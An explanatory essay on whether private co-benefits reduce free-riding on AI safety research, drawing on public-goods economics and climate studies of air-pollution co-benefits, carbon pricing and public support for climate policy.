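# Private co-benefits of AI safety research compared with the co-benefits of climate mitigation

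## Free-riding, public goods and co-benefits

A co-benefit is a gain from an action other than the action's main purpose. The term comes from climate policy. A country that closes coal plants to slow global warming also reduces soot in its own cities, whatever other countries do about their emissions. Safety research on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning work to lower the chance that AI systems cause harm, may have co-benefits too. A company that trains its models to follow instructions and fail less often lowers some risks to the public and probably also gets a product that sells better. If so, AI companies have a selfish reason to do some of the work that everyone needs, and there is less reason for the common worry that each will leave safety to the others. Whether the comparison holds depends on a few ideas from economics.

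### Two cases of free-riding

When a country cuts its carbon emissions, it slows warming for everybody, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. Nobody can exclude a country from the milder climate, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves just as much for the others. A good with these two properties is called a public good. Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for bringing the theory into modern economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, though the idea is older. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, contrast a stable climate with satellite networks, whose owners can lock out people who don't pay, and with ocean fish, which are open to every boat but run out.

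Emissions are an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the people who make the decision. The owner of a coal plant pays for the coal and the wages, but someone on another continent pays for part of the flood damage that the plant's emissions contribute to.

A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost of the cut but receives only a small share of the climate benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* attributes this kind of problem to three conditions: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute; a member's own contribution probably costs more than it returns to that member; and one member's choice hardly changes what the others do. A government can then reason that if other countries cut their emissions, it will benefit anyway, and if they don't, its own cut won't be enough to protect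 the climate. Either way, it saves money by holding back. When most governments reason like this, all of them end up worse off than if all had acted.

Free-riding is contributing too little to a public good because you benefit from others' contributions anyway. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, preferred the phrase "easy riding" because free-riders may still contribute something. The shortfall is the difference between the effort that would be best for everyone and the effort that self-interest produces.

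Suppose a company that builds very capable AI models spends money to lower the chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, such as people losing control of an AI system. If the work succeeds, it also protects the company's rivals and billions of people who have never bought anything from it, and the company cannot charge them for that protection. Its rivals can therefore leave the spending to others, just as a government reluctant to cut emissions can leave the cuts to other countries.

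Cutting emissions requires restraint, whereas AI safety requires both restraint, such as delaying the release of a risky model, and spending on research that would not otherwise exist. Nearly two hundred governments set climate policy, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. By his reasoning, cooperation should be easier on AI safety than on climate, but unlike Hume's neighbours, AI companies compete for the same customers, which may make cooperation harder.

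Cutting a tonne of carbon emissions has the same effect on the climate wherever it happens. Blomquist and colleagues point out that AI safety may instead depend on the weakest link, if unsafe development in one place endangers everyone, or on a single best shot, if one technical breakthrough can protect everyone who adopts it. In the weakest-link case, private returns that persuade most developers to invest in safety do little good if one careless developer ignores them.

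### How far AI safety is a public good

Blomquist and colleagues make the usual economic argument that markets may supply too little AI safety, because the benefits go to everyone and a company cannot capture them, but it bears the costs of its safety measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar argument about harms. When an AI system helps someone make intimate images of a real person without consent, the victim suffers a harm that the product's price does not reflect, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI systems, raises the concern that research findings spill over to people who did not pay for them, while the costs come up front. This is also the standard justification for public research grants.

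International bodies have adopted the term "public goods", but they do not all apply it to the same things. Blomquist and colleagues interpret the 2024 Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety as applying it to safety protocols and verification methods. That year's Manhattan Declaration applied it to scientific understanding of AI, and a United Nations advisory body also included institutions and infrastructure.

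A low risk of AI catastrophe is as clearly a public good as a stable climate is. A technique for making models safer may not be one, because its inventor can patent it or keep it secret. Customers pay for the reliability of a particular chatbot, as they do for the reliability of a car. So much of the work that companies call safety may not produce a public good, even though the most important outcome, a low risk of catastrophe, is one.

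Blomquist and colleagues also raise two objections to the framing. The first is that calling safety everybody's job may dilute the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the risk. This is a fair political concern, but it doesn't change the economics. The second is that companies may invest less if the label obliges them to share every advance. This objection holds only if companies expected to gain from keeping advances to themselves, so it assumes that safety work brings some private return.

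### What counts as a co-benefit

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a co-benefit in its 2022 glossary, *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, as a positive effect that a measure with one objective has on another objective. "Ancillary benefit" now means the same thing, but Alfredsson's *Co-Benefits of Climate Policy* notes that the IPCC once used "ancillary" for the side effects of climate policy and "co-benefits" for those of any policy. In the 1990s the common phrase was "secondary benefits". *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) observes that this phrase treated these benefits as less important than those for the climate.

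Free-riding depends on how much of an action's benefit goes to whoever decides to take it. That share is the private return, and a co-benefit counts towards it only if it goes to the decision-maker. For a country that cuts emissions, cleaner air mostly does. A 2017 report from the Grantham Research Institute, a climate-policy centre at the London School of Economics, contrasts cleaner air, which comes soon, is fairly certain and stays mainly at home, with the climate gains from a country's own cuts, which come decades later and go largely to other countries. Clean air over a city is still a public good for the people who live there, and is private only from the point of view of a national government comparing itself with other governments.

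Three other things resemble a co-benefit closely enough to cause trouble.

Co-benefits differ from an actor's own share of the global benefit. A country that would suffer two per cent of the world's climate damage gets two per cent of the climate benefit of its own cut, and it gets the same share when another country makes the cut. It gets cleaner air only if it closes its own plants. *Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy* (Finus and Rübbelke, 2008) includes this difference in its model: one part of a country's payoff rises with the total of everyone's cuts, and a separate part rises only with its own. The owners of an AI company likewise benefit from avoiding catastrophe, whether their own company or a rival does the safety work. Occasionally an actor's share is so large that paying for the whole good is worthwhile regardless of what others do. The economist Mancur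 Olson called a group with such a member privileged, and a leading state or company might be in that position. Its reason to act would then come from its share of the global benefit rather than from co-benefits.

Some measures would pay for themselves even without a public purpose, and their public benefit is a by-product. A factory that insulates its boilers because the fuel savings exceed the cost would do so even if nobody had heard of global warming, though its emissions still fall. The same is true of a company that stops its chatbot from inventing refund policies because customers complain. Self-interest therefore already produces more safety than the simple theory of public goods would predict, but this does not mean that anyone will do more than they do now. An advocate who tells such a company that safety pays has added nothing. The Grantham Research Institute similarly counts co-benefits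 only against what would have happened under existing policies.

A subsidy also rewards the actor for acting, but somebody else has to pay it. If other countries are the payers, each would rather leave the payment to the rest, which recreates the free-riding problem. A co-benefit comes from the activity itself, and Brumme and Rübbelke argue that co-benefits can therefore substitute for the side payments that treaties sometimes use to win over reluctant countries. The weakness of co-benefits is that nobody sets their size or chooses which kinds of work have them, whereas a government can aim a subsidy at exactly the work it wants and raise it until somebody does that work.

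### One activity, two results

Most of this literature uses a model from Cornes and Sandler. In it, each unit of a good that a person buys yields a fixed amount of a benefit only the buyer enjoys and a fixed amount of a public good. An activity that produces both is called an impure public good. Finus and Rübbelke treat climate policy as an impure public good.

Private benefits change how people respond to each other's contributions to a public good. When a good is purely public, people are usually expected to contribute less as others contribute more. Cornes and Sandler showed that this can reverse if the public and private benefits are complements, so that having more of the public one makes you value the private one more. Their example was NATO. Nuclear weapons deter attacks on every ally, while conventional forces mostly protect the place where they are stationed, and their owner can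 withdraw them. Once the alliance planned to meet an attack in stages, beginning with conventional fighting in Europe, its European members could no longer rely entirely on the nuclear deterrent. Murdoch and Sandler predicted that an ally would then cut its own spending less in response to the others' spending, or even raise it, and data from nine allies supported the prediction. Cornes and Sandler wrote that the private output "can serve a privatising role, not unlike the establishment of property rights". Finus and Rübbelke still expect countries to usually provide too little of an impure public good, because part of what each provides goes to others.

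Cities build metro lines mainly to cut congestion and road deaths, but the lines also lower carbon emissions. The Grantham Research Institute classes this as transport policy with a climate co-benefit, rather than climate policy with a co-benefit. Cornes and Sandler's definition of an impure public good doesn't depend on motive, so it covers a metro regardless of who built it and why. In their model, it likewise makes no difference whether a company trains its AI to obey instructions out of concern for humanity or for revenue.

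A filter on a coal plant's chimney removes soot but not carbon, so it cleans the local air without helping the climate. It is not an impure public good with respect to the climate, but it weakens the case for measures that are, because a government that wants only clean air can buy the filter instead. The Grantham Research Institute replies that wind and solar power avoid both the pollution and the expense of filters, but this depends on costs, which could differ elsewhere. Similarly, an AI company that only wants to avoid embarrassment can block offensive words in its chatbot's answers without changing the underlying model. Customers see a politer product, but the chance of a disaster stays the same. Private benefits lead a company to produce the public benefit only when it has no cheaper way to get the private benefits alone.

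When a laboratory invents a training method that makes models more reliable and publishes it, its competitors' products improve along with its own. The gain extends beyond the laboratory but not to the whole world. The economist James Buchanan, in the chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called such in-between goods "impure". Cornes and Sandler use the word in a different sense, which regularly causes confusion, and "impure public good" here always has their meaning. Buchanan's in-between goods are still a difficulty for the AI case, because a return shared with competitors gives a laboratory only a weak reason to fund the work.

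### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument from co-benefits, as it applies to AI, goes like this:

1. Work that makes AI systems safer brings a private return.
2. The return goes to whoever decides how much of that work to do.
3. The same work lowers the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone.
4. The return is large enough to change the decision.
5. So free-riding on safety falls.

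Any of the first four can be false while the rest are true, so each is tested separately below.

For climate mitigation, the first and third premises follow almost directly from physics, because burning less coal produces less soot and less carbon dioxide. Estimates support the fourth, and some of them put the value of cleaner air above the average cost of cutting carbon in most of the largest emitters. The second is weaker than it looks, because the government that sets the policy answers to the people who breathe the air, but the owner of the power plant may not.

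For AI, even the link between the first premise and the third is in doubt. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a clear mechanism for the first. Travel agencies lose reputation when their chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, so they will pay for a safer model, and the supplier can earn money by making its model safer. However, the paper covers only lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it gives no reason to believe that the market pays anyone to prevent a catastrophe.

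Private co-benefits can reduce free-riding and still leave it severe. If the private return were large enough, every actor would do the work without a treaty, so Finus and Rübbelke set that case aside. When the return is smaller, co-benefits in two of their three models lead countries both inside and outside a climate treaty to cut emissions more, but leave the incentive to stay outside mostly unchanged.

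## How large climate co-benefits are and who receives them

Most of the co-benefits that economists have measured from cutting carbon emissions are deaths avoided through cleaner air. In most countries, burning less coal accounts for the largest share. Researchers usually express co-benefits in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) so that they can compare them with the cost of cutting emissions.

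### From a chimney to a sum of money

Burning coal releases fine particles, less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs and enter the bloodstream. It also releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, gases that form more fine particles in the air. People who breathe these particles for years are more likely to die of heart disease, stroke and lung cancer. Unlike carbon dioxide, the particles drop out of the air within days or weeks, so when a coal plant runs less, the people living downwind benefit first.

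Researchers estimate the gain by working from emissions to exposure, then to deaths, and then to a monetary value. Parry, Veung and Heine (2014), in *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?*, describe these steps for coal. They start with the amount of each pollutant that a country's plants release per unit of energy, then estimate the share that people inhale, called the intake fraction. Good estimates of this fraction existed for the average coal plant in China, counting people up to 2,000 kilometres away because tall chimneys send smoke a long way. For other countries, they adjusted the Chinese figure by the number of people living at each distance from the plants. This method ignores differences in wind, but checks against a regional air-quality model suggested that the errors were mostly small and showed no consistent bias.

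The step from exposure to deaths uses the relative risk: how many times likelier a person is to die of a disease at a given level of pollution than in clean air. Scovronick, Shiwang and colleagues (2026), in *Global climate justice and the future of air quality co-benefits*, calculate it like this for each disease and age group:

deaths from pollution = population × death rate from the disease × (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

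Suppose 10,000 people in a region die of heart disease each year and the relative risk from air pollution is 1.25. Pollution then causes a fifth of those deaths, or 2,000. If a climate policy cleans the air enough to lower the relative risk to 1.11, the share falls to about a tenth, and the policy avoids about 1,000 deaths a year.

The last step is to put a monetary value on those deaths. Economists use what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, scaled up to one death. Parry and colleagues start from $3.7 million per death for the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and assume that the value rises by 0.8 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income. A death in a country with a tenth of the average OECD income is therefore valued at about $590,000.

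Putting a money value on avoided deaths is the most disputed step, and the US government has decided to stop doing it for health gains from cleaner air. Many people find it offensive that a death in a poor country should count for a sixth as much as a death in a rich one. This objection has much more force when someone adds up benefits across countries to decide what the world should do than when the question is what one country would do in its own interest. In that case, the country's own willingness to pay is what matters.

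The number of deaths is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues cite 3.7 million deaths a year worldwide from outdoor air pollution, while a later estimate is 7.5 to 10.3 million from fine particles alone. Researchers choose between several curves linking exposure to deaths, and the choice can change the estimate a lot.

### The carbon price a selfish country would choose

Parry and colleagues asked how high a carbon price each country would want if it ignored the climate. They looked at the twenty largest emitters, which produced 80 per cent of the world's energy-related CO2 in 2010. They counted reductions in air pollution and, because a carbon price also makes people drive less, in traffic jams, accidents and road damage.

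For each fuel, they take the local harm per tonne of CO2 and subtract any tax that users already pay on it. They then average the results for coal, natural gas, petrol and diesel, weighting each fuel by its share of the emissions cut. In a hypothetical country, coal does $60 of untaxed harm per tonne and provides three quarters of the cut. Petrol provides the rest, and the tax on it already exceeds the harm it does by $40 per tonne. The best carbon price for that country is three quarters of $60 minus one quarter of $40, or $35 a tonne.

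The emissions-weighted average for the twenty was $57.50 a tonne. At the time, the US government estimated that a tonne did $35 of climate damage worldwide, and permits in the European Union's carbon market sold for less than $10. On these figures, a typical large emitter's own co-benefits justified a higher carbon price than the US estimate of global climate damage did.

Prices varied widely around the average. China's was $63, almost all of it from coal, the United States' was $36, and Australia's was only $11.50. Saudi Arabia's was $291 although it burned no coal, and just over half of that reflects the government's fuel subsidies, which it could abolish. Brazil's price was minus $23 because it uses little coal and its taxes on motor fuel already exceed the local harm from driving. A Brazilian government that cared only about these local effects would make carbon cheaper, and the country's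 emissions would rise.

If each of the twenty countries had adopted its own best price, their combined emissions would have been 13.5 per cent lower, a cut equal to 10.8 per cent of the global total. China's emissions would have fallen by about 17 per cent, and those of Australia, Canada, Italy and South Africa by less than 6 per cent. The cut is small for such a high price because Parry and colleagues assume that a 10 per cent rise in the price of coal reduces its use by only 2.5 per cent, even in the long run, since coal plants last for decades. When they made all fuel use 50 per cent more responsive to price, the cut grew to 19.3 per cent, and when they made it 50 per cent less responsive, the cut shrank to 7.1 per cent. The best price stayed at $57.5 in both cases, because responsiveness changes how many tonnes a country cuts but not the local gain from each tonne.

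The carbon price depends heavily on the value placed on local damage. Halving all the damage figures lowers the price to about $29, and raising them by half increases it to about $86. A carbon price makes energy more expensive, which slightly discourages work and investment. If the government uses the revenue to cut other taxes, the net benefit roughly doubles on average. If it wastes the money or gives the permits away, the twenty countries as a group lose more than they gain from the co-benefits. Parry and colleagues leave out the cost of moving workers and capital between industries, and the losses of fuel exporters when world prices fall.

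I would not rely on the exact figures, but the high price and modest cut illustrate a broader point. A large private return on each tonne avoided can still produce only a small fall in total emissions, because the cheap reductions run out.

### What self-interest does to the temperature

Parry and colleagues studied a single year and left out effects on the climate. *The importance of health co-benefits under different climate policy cooperation frameworks* (Scovronick, Anthoff and colleagues, 2021) projects emissions and warming over the following centuries. It uses a standard economic model of the climate that divides the world into twelve regions, and adds the effect of cleaner air on deaths.

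The researchers compared three ways of making climate policy. In the first, the world adopts a single carbon price that does the most good overall at the least cost. In the second, based on regional equity, regions still cooperate, but rich ones face higher prices than poor ones. In the third, based on self-interest, each region weighs its own costs against its own climate and health benefits and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no region can do better by changing its policy alone. The researchers modelled each approach with and without the health gains.

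Health gains led to large extra emissions cuts in all three. Under cooperation, they brought cumulative emissions below a trillion tonnes of carbon and lowered peak warming from around 3°C to well below it. The most striking change under self-interest was in India, which made modest cuts throughout the century without the health gains but stopped emitting carbon by about 2070 with them, whatever other countries did. China and sub-Saharan Africa also cut noticeably more.

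Yet when each region acts in its own interest, the world still warms by 5.1°C at its peak. Europe, Japan and the United States gain little health from cutting carbon, because their air is already fairly clean or their carbon emissions are less closely linked to their air pollution. Their cuts would mainly benefit other people, so they don't make them out of self-interest. Several rich regions, including the United States, Japan and Russia, do best in the scenario without cooperation, since they pay little and still benefit from other regions' cuts.

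The researchers checked whether they had set too low a value on health. They normally value a year of life at two years of average local income. At 16 years of income, warming under self-interest peaks at 3.9°C, and at 32 years it peaks at 3.5°C. Peak warming falls to 2.5°C only at 128 years of income, an implausibly high value.

If anything, the model overstates how far self-interest would lead governments to cut emissions. It treats Africa as a single decision-maker, although its dozens of governments would each count only their own share of the climate damage. It also assumes that governments fully value their people's health. As Scovronick and colleagues admit, they often don't, or the air would already be cleaner. On the other hand, the model counts only deaths from fine particles and leaves out illness and lost crops. I doubt those omissions are large enough to close the gap, given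 how much the value of health has to rise before the temperature comes down.

### Who breathes the cleaner air

In the most recent estimates, the gains are large and concentrated in a few places. Scovronick and colleagues (2026) compared a world without climate policy, which warms by about 3.6°C by 2100, with two routes to limiting warming to 2°C. Either route avoids more than 13.5 million early deaths from air pollution between 2020 and 2050, mostly in middle-income countries. On the cheapest route, which uses one carbon price everywhere, the concentration of fine particles in 2050 is about 16.5 micrograms per cubic metre lower in India than without climate policy, and about 0.5 micrograms lower in the United States.

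The other route moves more of the cuts to rich countries for fairness. The climate benefit is practically the same, but this route saves nearly 4 million fewer people from air pollution, and almost all of that loss falls in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. A poor country that lets richer ones do more of the cutting saves money, but its air stays more polluted. India's health gains are so large that it does better on the cheapest route, even though it pays more for its cuts.

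Air pollution also crosses borders, which weakens the claim that clean air is a private return. In *National climate action can ameliorate, perpetuate, or exacerbate international air pollution inequalities* (2026), Nawaz and Henze traced which countries' emissions cause deaths in which other countries. They found that between 0.32 and 1.32 million fewer people would die of air pollution in 2040 under 24 possible futures than under a worst case. China and India together would see 52 to 63 per cent of the avoided deaths.

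Worldwide, 23 to 28 per cent of the gain from cleaner air comes from cuts made in other countries, and the rest comes from each country's own cuts. China and India pull the foreign share down because they are huge and get most of their cleaner air from their own cuts. In the average country, about two thirds of the gain comes from abroad. Such a country would get most of the cleaner air even if it made no cuts itself, so only the remaining third gives it a self-interested reason to act. Neighbours can also benefit unequally from each other's cuts. In one scenario, Spain's cuts save more than four times as many lives in Portugal as Portugal's save in Spain.

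The clean-air co-benefit comes closest to a private return in China and India, which helps the climate because both are among the largest emitters. For a small country surrounded by others, clean air is partly a public good shared with its neighbours, so each can free-ride on the others' efforts.

A much larger estimate comes from an assessment of 25 measures against warming and air pollution, published in September 2026 by the UN Environment Programme and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. *Investing in climate and clean air action can deliver 15-fold returns*, a summary by IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose staff worked on the assessment, reports about $15 of benefits for every dollar spent. The measures could prevent 144 million early deaths by 2050, 96 million of them from outdoor pollution. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Economic Assessment of Integrated Climate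 and Clean Air Action* (2026) gives a benefit-to-cost ratio between 3 and 26 in every region.

Only 4 of the 25 measures behind these figures are long-term climate measures, so the figures do not measure the co-benefit of cutting carbon. The other 21 deal with clean air and near-term warming, and the package includes cleaner cooking and heating at home. The $15 also includes the climate benefit itself. By 2100 cleaner air makes up almost half of the total, and its value exceeds the cost of the whole package within a decade. That is a good reason to adopt the package, but it doesn't show how much of the health gain a country would lose if it adopted only the clean-air part.

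### Is most climate action in a country's own interest?

*Nationally self-interested climate change mitigation* (Green, 2015) goes further than any of these models. Green argues that countries could make most of the cuts needed to end carbon emissions at a net gain to themselves, even without counting the climate benefits. If he is right, economists are wrong to treat climate change mainly as a free-riding problem, and the burden of proof should fall on those who say that cutting emissions is a sacrifice.

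Green counts an action as self-interested if it makes the country's economy larger in the long run, including benefits that have no market price. Some actions pass this test before any co-benefits are counted. Insulation and efficient machines save more on fuel than they cost, and wind and solar power were already the cheapest source of electricity in many places when he wrote. Other actions pass once he adds the co-benefits. He cites an estimate that deaths from fine particles cost about $70 per tonne of emissions in developing countries and $150 in developed ones, which is two to four times the official US figure for climate damage. He also cites patent research which found that other inventors cite clean inventions 43 per cent more often than dirty ones, and that about half of this spillover of knowledge stays in the inventor's country.

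He also argues, more originally, that some actions pay off only in combination. Subsidising solar panels may lose money at first, but with new power lines, a carbon tax and enough time, it makes clean energy permanently cheaper than coal. He cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that a shift to clean energy would need about $40 trillion of extra investment by 2050 and save $115 trillion in fuel. Even with future savings discounted at 10 per cent a year, the world would save a net $8 trillion. Parry and colleagues look at a single year with fixed technology, so their analysis leaves out these gains.

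I find this persuasive for a good part of the cuts, but not for most of them. The $70 and $150 figures come from dividing the cost of deaths from all outdoor particles by a year's emissions, but some of those particles don't come from fossil fuels. An average is also a poor guide to the benefit of cutting the next tonne. Green cites Parry and colleagues for the size of pollution costs, and they estimated that self-interest would justify a cut of 13.5 per cent.

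Green's test is lenient because an action passes if it leaves the country better off than doing nothing, even if another use of the money would help it more. He concedes that a very poor country might do better to spend scarce funds on schools or clinics. He also leaves the discount rate open, and a high rate removes much of the gain from investments whose benefits come decades later.

Sets of actions that need several countries bring back the cooperation problem Green wants to get rid of. He defines a contingency risk, the danger that a country takes the early, costly steps and the later ones never follow. He says this risk grows with the number of actions, the time they take and the number of countries involved. Each country has to trust the others to finish the set. That may be easier than persuading them to make sacrifices, because everyone gains if the whole set is completed.

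Green argues that countries haven't already taken all these profitable measures because domestic industries and institutions that grew up with fossil fuels stand in the way. The 2026 UN assessment partly supports him. It identifies poor coordination and weak enforcement as the main barriers and estimates that they could delay its measures by almost eight years. But if the owners of coal plants can block a policy that benefits the country as a whole, the national gain isn't reaching the people who make the decision, and the government will act nearly as it would if there were no gain.

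### Scrubbers and filters

The most serious objection to counting clean air as a reason to cut carbon is that a government can clean the air and keep burning coal. It can fit plants with chimney filters, or with scrubbers that wash sulphur dioxide out of the exhaust.

How much the objection matters depends on what the government would otherwise do. Suppose a plant does $60 of harm to local health for every tonne of CO2, and a scrubber would remove nine tenths of that harm at a cost of $15 a tonne. If the government would otherwise leave the smoke untreated, closing the plant brings a health gain of $60 a tonne. If it would otherwise fit the scrubber, closing the plant saves the $15 cost and prevents the remaining $6 of harm, a benefit of only $21 a tonne. Nearby residents breathe the same air after the closure in both cases, but the co-benefit of the carbon cut is almost two thirds smaller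 in the second.

The $57.5 price from Parry and colleagues counts only the pollution from plants that already have controls. When they used the average for all plants, the price rose to $85.5, and China's rose from $63 to $122. So about half of China's co-benefit on the broader measure exists only because some plants lack equipment that the government could require. The other half would remain even if every plant had that equipment, because controlled plants still pollute. Parry and colleagues agree that a direct charge on local pollution would be the ideal policy, but they defend carbon pricing as a substitute because no country has such charges in full and getting them will probably take a long time.

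That defence was reasonable in 2014, and still is where governments cannot enforce pollution rules. But under that defence, the co-benefit results from bad policy and shrinks as the policy improves. The 2021 model assumed that countries would carry out their existing and planned clean-air laws and go no further. The modellers noted that if the air ends up cleaner than that, self-interest will justify smaller carbon cuts.

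The 2026 study by Scovronick and colleagues includes an extra scenario in which rich countries make more of the carbon cuts, and poorer countries fit scrubbers and similar equipment until their air is as clean as on the cheapest route to 2°C. This scenario came out best of all those the study compared. For almost all the poorer countries, the money saved by cutting less carbon was more than enough to pay for the equipment. As the researchers say, this approach combines fairness with health. But it also weakens the hope that concern for clean air will push poorer countries to give up coal, because they can get the same health benefits for less money.

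Replacing coal can still improve health where plants could use scrubbers, because scrubbers need money, maintenance and inspectors, and an owner can switch them off to save power. Where wind and solar power cost about the same as coal with scrubbers, even a small health gain can make them the better choice. But the co-benefit is only the health gain beyond what the government would achieve with the cheapest clean-air policy it would really adopt, and most headline figures are larger than that.

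### A country's own share of climate damage

Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?*, estimate that each tonne of CO2 does $226 of climate damage to the United States and $216 to the European Union. Comparing this with the cost of cutting emissions, they conclude that it would pay the United States to decarbonise 86 per cent of its economy by 2050, and the European Union 84 per cent, even if nobody else acted. Their estimate counts avoided climate damage, which is the direct benefit of mitigation rather than a co-benefit. About 23 per cent would pay even without climate damage, which gives some support to Green's view that some decarbonisation is profitable anyway.

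Earlier studies found much smaller damage because they compared hot and cool years within each country. Bilal and Känzig instead use changes in average global temperature caused by natural events such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They argue that global temperature tracks droughts, storms and heat waves much better than national temperature does. In their data, a 1°C shock lowers output per person in both the United States and the European Union by more than 10 per cent at the peak of its effect. The older approach gives domestic damage of $22 a tonne for the United States and $28 for the European Union, which would justify decarbonising about 30 per cent of either economy.

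The result depends entirely on the new damage estimate, which first appeared in Bilal and Känzig (2024), *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. The estimate implies that a further 2°C of warming by 2100 would cut output in both economies to about half of what it would otherwise be. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, says in a commentary that the figures are far above those in much of the established literature and that the uncertainty is unresolved. Bilal and Känzig advise some caution because their margins of error are wide. They also had no comparable cost figures for Europe, so they applied the American ones.

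Even if Bilal and Känzig are right, they measure each country's own share of the global benefit, so the United States avoids the same $226 of damage whether it or India cuts a tonne of carbon dioxide. Scrubbers don't reduce climate damage, so the scrubber objection doesn't apply to their result. But a country's share of that damage grows with the size of its economy, and they accept that smaller countries may not find it worthwhile to act alone. Even for the United States, $226 is only about a sixth of the $1,367 of damage they estimate each tonne does worldwide. A small country with dirty coal plants upwind of its cities gets almost no climate benefit from its own cuts, but may still benefit greatly from cleaner air.

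## Whether co-benefits win support for climate policy

A country can gain from cutting carbon emissions and still not do it, because voters and officials have to approve the cuts. Advocates of co-benefits hope that local gains will persuade them, since someone who cares little about sea levels in 2100 may care about a child's asthma or nearby jobs.

Whether co-benefits win support for climate policy depends on how they reach people. A politician can tell voters that a policy will also clean the air, a parliament can add a benefit such as retraining for coal miners, or people can notice a benefit themselves after living with the policy for a few years. Most of the experiments test the first two, and there is much less evidence about the third.

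### Telling people about the benefit

*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total. Each participant received a randomly assigned text that justified climate policy by lower climate risk (the usual reason), economic gains, stronger communities or better health. The experiments then measured support for government climate policy and used two other measures of people's readiness to help cut emissions themselves.

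The choice of text made almost no difference to any of these measures. The new reasons should have worked best on people who doubt that climate change is serious, but any large estimates for that group were towards lower support, and even those could have been due to chance. An earlier experiment had found that such reasons could persuade sceptics, but Bernauer and McGrath reused much of its wording and did not get the same result. They suggest that survey participants arrive "pre-treated", having heard competing arguments about climate policy for years, so one more paragraph changes little. They advised governments to keep climate risk as the main justification, because public attention is limited and a new message might crowd out the old one. With at most a few hundred readers per text, though, they could have missed a small effect.

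Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In October 2020 they surveyed 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw five pairs of short messages and picked the one in each pair that would make them more likely to support climate policy. The researchers randomly varied four features of the messages: whether they described a threat or an opportunity; the topic (health, the environment, the economy or migration); who would be affected (the reader, the community, the country or the world); and when (now, by 2030 or by 2050). If a feature made no difference, messages containing it would win half the time.

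Environmental messages won more than half the time in all five countries. Health messages did too, except in Germany, where the result was unclear. Migration messages lost more than half the time in all five countries, and messages about the economy had no clear effect in any of them.

The two studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. Bernauer and McGrath compared how much people supported climate policy after reading different texts, while Dasandi and colleagues asked people which of two texts was more persuasive. A forced choice like this can rank messages even if none of them changes anyone's mind. For example, a voter who opposes every climate policy may still slightly prefer the health message to the migration one. That voter's choice would count in favour of health in the five-country survey but would show no effect in the American experiments, because the voter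 would oppose the policy after reading either text.

Dasandi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They dropped the respondents who would pay nothing for climate policy and got similar results. They also asked how much people would pay each month under each message, and the answers matched the choices. But people gave those answers just after comparing the messages side by side, which people rarely do in ordinary life. The survey also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were unusually concerned about health.

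Even taken at face value, the five-country survey gives limited support to the idea that personal gains persuade people. Environmental messages, which are close to the usual justification for climate policy, worked in more countries than health messages did. People generally preferred messages about effects on the world to ones about effects on themselves. Half of the health messages presented climate change as a threat to health, which is a reason to prevent warming, not a co-benefit like cleaner air. The most encouraging result is that health messages did better than average with people who were not worried about climate change, mainly in China and the United States. These people made up a quarter of the American sample and less than 17 per cent elsewhere.

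Messages about clean air may also achieve little because most people already believe them. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries that produce 72 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. In the high-income countries, 69 per cent of respondents agreed that a carbon tax whose revenue is returned to people as cash would reduce air pollution, but only 37 per cent supported the tax and only 20 per cent thought their own household would gain financially.

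Self-interest and cleaner air both seem to matter to support for climate policies. Three beliefs predicted support: that a policy would cut emissions, that it would not hurt poorer households, and that the respondent's own household would not lose. The last explained about 15 per cent of the differences in support between people, more than any other belief. The belief that a policy would reduce air pollution explained about 10 per cent, and worry about climate change only about 4 per cent.

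These are correlations, and people who dislike a policy for political reasons may convince themselves that it will cost them money and won't improve the air. To test for this, the researchers rewarded about 1,000 Americans for correct answers to factual questions. The rewards barely changed the answers or the link between beliefs and support. People were therefore probably not giving answers they knew to be false, but they could still have sincerely convinced themselves that their answers were true.

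The same researchers also showed videos to randomly chosen respondents. A short one about the damage from climate change barely affected support for policies, though it made people more willing to donate money and sign a petition. A five-minute video on how three climate policies work, including their costs and who would gain, raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. In Germany, where only 27 per cent supported the tax without the video, it added about 15 percentage points. The video worked by correcting a belief about who pays. Across all the countries, the share who believed that low-income people would gain from the tax rose from 30 to 47 per cent.

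### Adding a benefit to the policy

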